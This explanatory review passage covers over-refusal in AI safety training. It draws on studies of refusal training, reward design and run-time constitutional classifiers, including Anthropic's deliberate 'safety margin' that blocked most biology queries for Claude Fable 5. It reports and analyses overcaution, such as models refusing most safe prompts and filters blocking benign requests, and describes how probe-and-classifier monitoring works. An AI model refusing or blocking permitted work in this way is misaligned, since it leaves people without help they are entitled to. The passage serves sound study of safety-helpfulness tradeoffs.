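López-Ávila and colleagues wanted a model to refuse requests for political propaganda or manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. The strongest version of their refusal-only training raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on the harmful political prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also lowered the model's average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model then refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%, although few of those prompts are related to political persuasion.

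A classifier helped define this target too. A harmful prompt entered the training data with its own response only if WildGuard, a guard model that also detects refusals, classified that response as a refusal. This check can confirm that the model refuses, but it can't detect whether the model has learned to refuse too widely. As in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, over-refusal became severe when the training data contained no harmless prompts.

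The researchers added about 5,000 harmless political prompts, each made as a matched pair with a harmful prompt on the same subject. One harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and its harmful partner asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious. Training used only the harmless prompt from each pair. For harmless prompts, the loss keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original model, like the retain loss in LIRA.

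The harmless halves of the matched pairs reduced over-refusal on similar political questions but not elsewhere. In a comparison at a later stage of training, they cut refusals of held-out harmless political prompts from 53.0% to 4.6%, while refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. The pattern was the same in a second model. Matched prompts on one subject therefore don't prevent over-refusal on others, so a developer would need them for every subject where the boundary matters.

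FakeHarm, a separate dataset from the same paper, covers harmless prompts with alarming words more generally. It has 18 types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, political metaphors and historical questions. The generator produced 12,175 prompts. Filtering with WildGuard removed 157 that it classified as harmful and another 63 that the target model had not complied with, leaving 11,955.

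When a guard model filters harmless examples, it removes the ones it mistakes for harmful, and these are among the most useful for training. In FakeHarm, the filter removed only about 1.3% of the prompts as harmful, so the loss was probably small. The rate was higher for some types, at 6% for statistics and for journalism and satire. A low rate can also mean that the prompts were easy. The target model had already answered almost all of them before safety training, so FakeHarm mainly preserves good behaviour that the refusal training would have damaged.

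Adding FakeHarm reduced over-refusal on XSTest, but the paper is inconsistent about its effect on safety. According to the main text, it also reduced unsafe responses, but according to the plot's caption, it raised them from near zero. The caption is more plausible because refusal-only training had left very few unsafe responses to remove.

The source of the answers may matter as well as the choice of prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues kept the same ordinary harmless prompts but replaced answers from an outside dataset with the target model's own answers, checked by WildGuard. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one setup and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, with a modest increase in unsafe responses. Because the source and the checking of the answers both changed, the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. Most of these results come from single training runs, and repeating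 some runs with a different random seed changed XSTest refusals by up to 8 points.

### Training on reasons without the refusal phrase

Most refusals in safety datasets begin with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only whether the responses to the harmful requests contained the stock phrase, the reason or both.

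Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained on the phrase and the reason, 48% with the phrase alone, and 71% with the reason alone. The rate was 80% with reasons that named the specific danger in the request and 66% with generic reasons. A generic reason fits any request, so it gives the model less information about what made a particular request harmful.

Moving the stock phrase from the beginning of the response to the end also raised compliance, from 39% to 60%. Changing the phrase's meaning had a smaller effect. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, compliance was only 44%. Using 15 different refusal phrases raised it to 55%. A fixed opening seems to give the model an easy choice at the first word, which it can base on alarming words in the prompt.

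Without the phrase, the models answered slightly more direct harmful requests. In one test, Llama answered 6% of the prompts instead of 2%, and Mistral answered 6% instead of none. On four benchmarks of mostly adversarial prompts, average harmful compliance was about the same either way. For Llama, it was 21% with the phrase and 20% without it. The method requires no new prompts, so a developer could combine it with harmless examples that look harmful.

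### Rewards that count both failures

In reinforcement learning, the reward itself can cause over-refusal. Suppose half of the prompts are malign, and the reward is −1 for each harmful answer and 0 for anything else. A model that refuses everything gets an average reward of 0, the best possible. A model that refuses 95% of malign prompts and 1% of benign ones gets −0.025, so training would favour the model that refuses everything, even though it is useless.

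If a needless refusal also loses 1 point, the model that refuses everything averages −0.5 and the more selective model averages −0.03. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) were an early use of this idea. A language model graded each response against written rules that covered both needless refusals and failures to refuse.

A reward that penalizes both answering malign requests and refusing benign ones still depends on how requests are labeled. If a classifier supplies the labels and wrongly marks a benign request as malign, the model earns a higher reward for refusing it than for answering it. Penalizing both failures corrects a one-sided reward, but it doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes.

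### Judging the response

OpenAI's safe-completion training relies less on such labels, because its reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score. Suppose someone asks a chemistry question whose answer has both good and bad uses. A fully detailed answer might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0. A refusal might score 1 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, and an answer limited to general principles might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The model can learn to give the general answer without determining why the person asked.

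If the safety score is correct, a full answer to a harmless question, such as how to kill a Python process, scores 1 on both measures and easily beats a refusal. But a judge that reacted to the word "kill" could give the answer a safety score of 0, and the refusal would then rank higher. The response gives the judge more evidence than the request alone, since a list of programming commands is clearly harmless, but the judge can still make mistakes.

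### Filters at run time

A developer can also use the classifier to filter conversations instead of using it in training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and prohibited content.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations with Claude, or about 19 additional refusals. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

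*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version that uses less compute. A linear probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. Because an alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, the developer can make the probe sensitive without causing many refusals. During a month-long trial from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, so the second check cleared about 99% of the exchanges that the probe passed on.

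The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. A classifier that read each response together with the request refused 0.038%, and the final system refused slightly more. The comparison suggests that reading the response in context reduces needless refusals, although the two designs also used classifiers of different sizes.

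The 0.05% flag rate includes correct flags. When nearly all traffic is benign, the false-positive rate (the share of benign exchanges that the system flags) can't be much higher than 0.05%. Most of the flags could still be wrong. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were malign and the system caught 95% of these, about four in five flags would be false alarms. The flag rate is low partly because the system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about.

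### Anthropic's safety margin

An average over all traffic can hide much higher rates of mistaken flags in particular subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than larger classifiers did. The problem became much more visible with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes Anthropic as saying the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure also includes both correct and mistaken flags.

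The rate was far higher for biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards affected the result.

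Anthropic made this choice deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably benign. A simple calculation shows why a developer might want one. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is malign, $H$ the cost of answering a malign request and $c$ the cost of blocking a benign one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

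$$pH > (1-p)c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{c+H}.$$

If answering a malign request is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a benign one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malign. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would then block mostly benign requests. These refusals result from how the developer weighs the two harms, so a more accurate classifier would reduce them but might not eliminate them.

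In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules for biology to allow more harmless uses, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content. If so, most of the earlier flags were false alarms, as the base-rate calculation would suggest. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.

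The newer figures on false alarms are mixed. A cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added in June 2026 blocks one reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cybersecurity abilities. As of September 2026, Anthropic ranks its classifiers for biology, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) and the development of frontier language models among those with the lowest false-positive rates.

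The biology case shows the main practical advantage of a filter. Anthropic could correct much of the over-blocking within two months by replacing the classifier. If it had trained the model itself to refuse biology questions, it would have had to retrain it and check that the refusals had not spread to other subjects. But a filter works only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone who runs a model with public parameters can leave the filter out, so the developer of such a model has to train the refusals into it.
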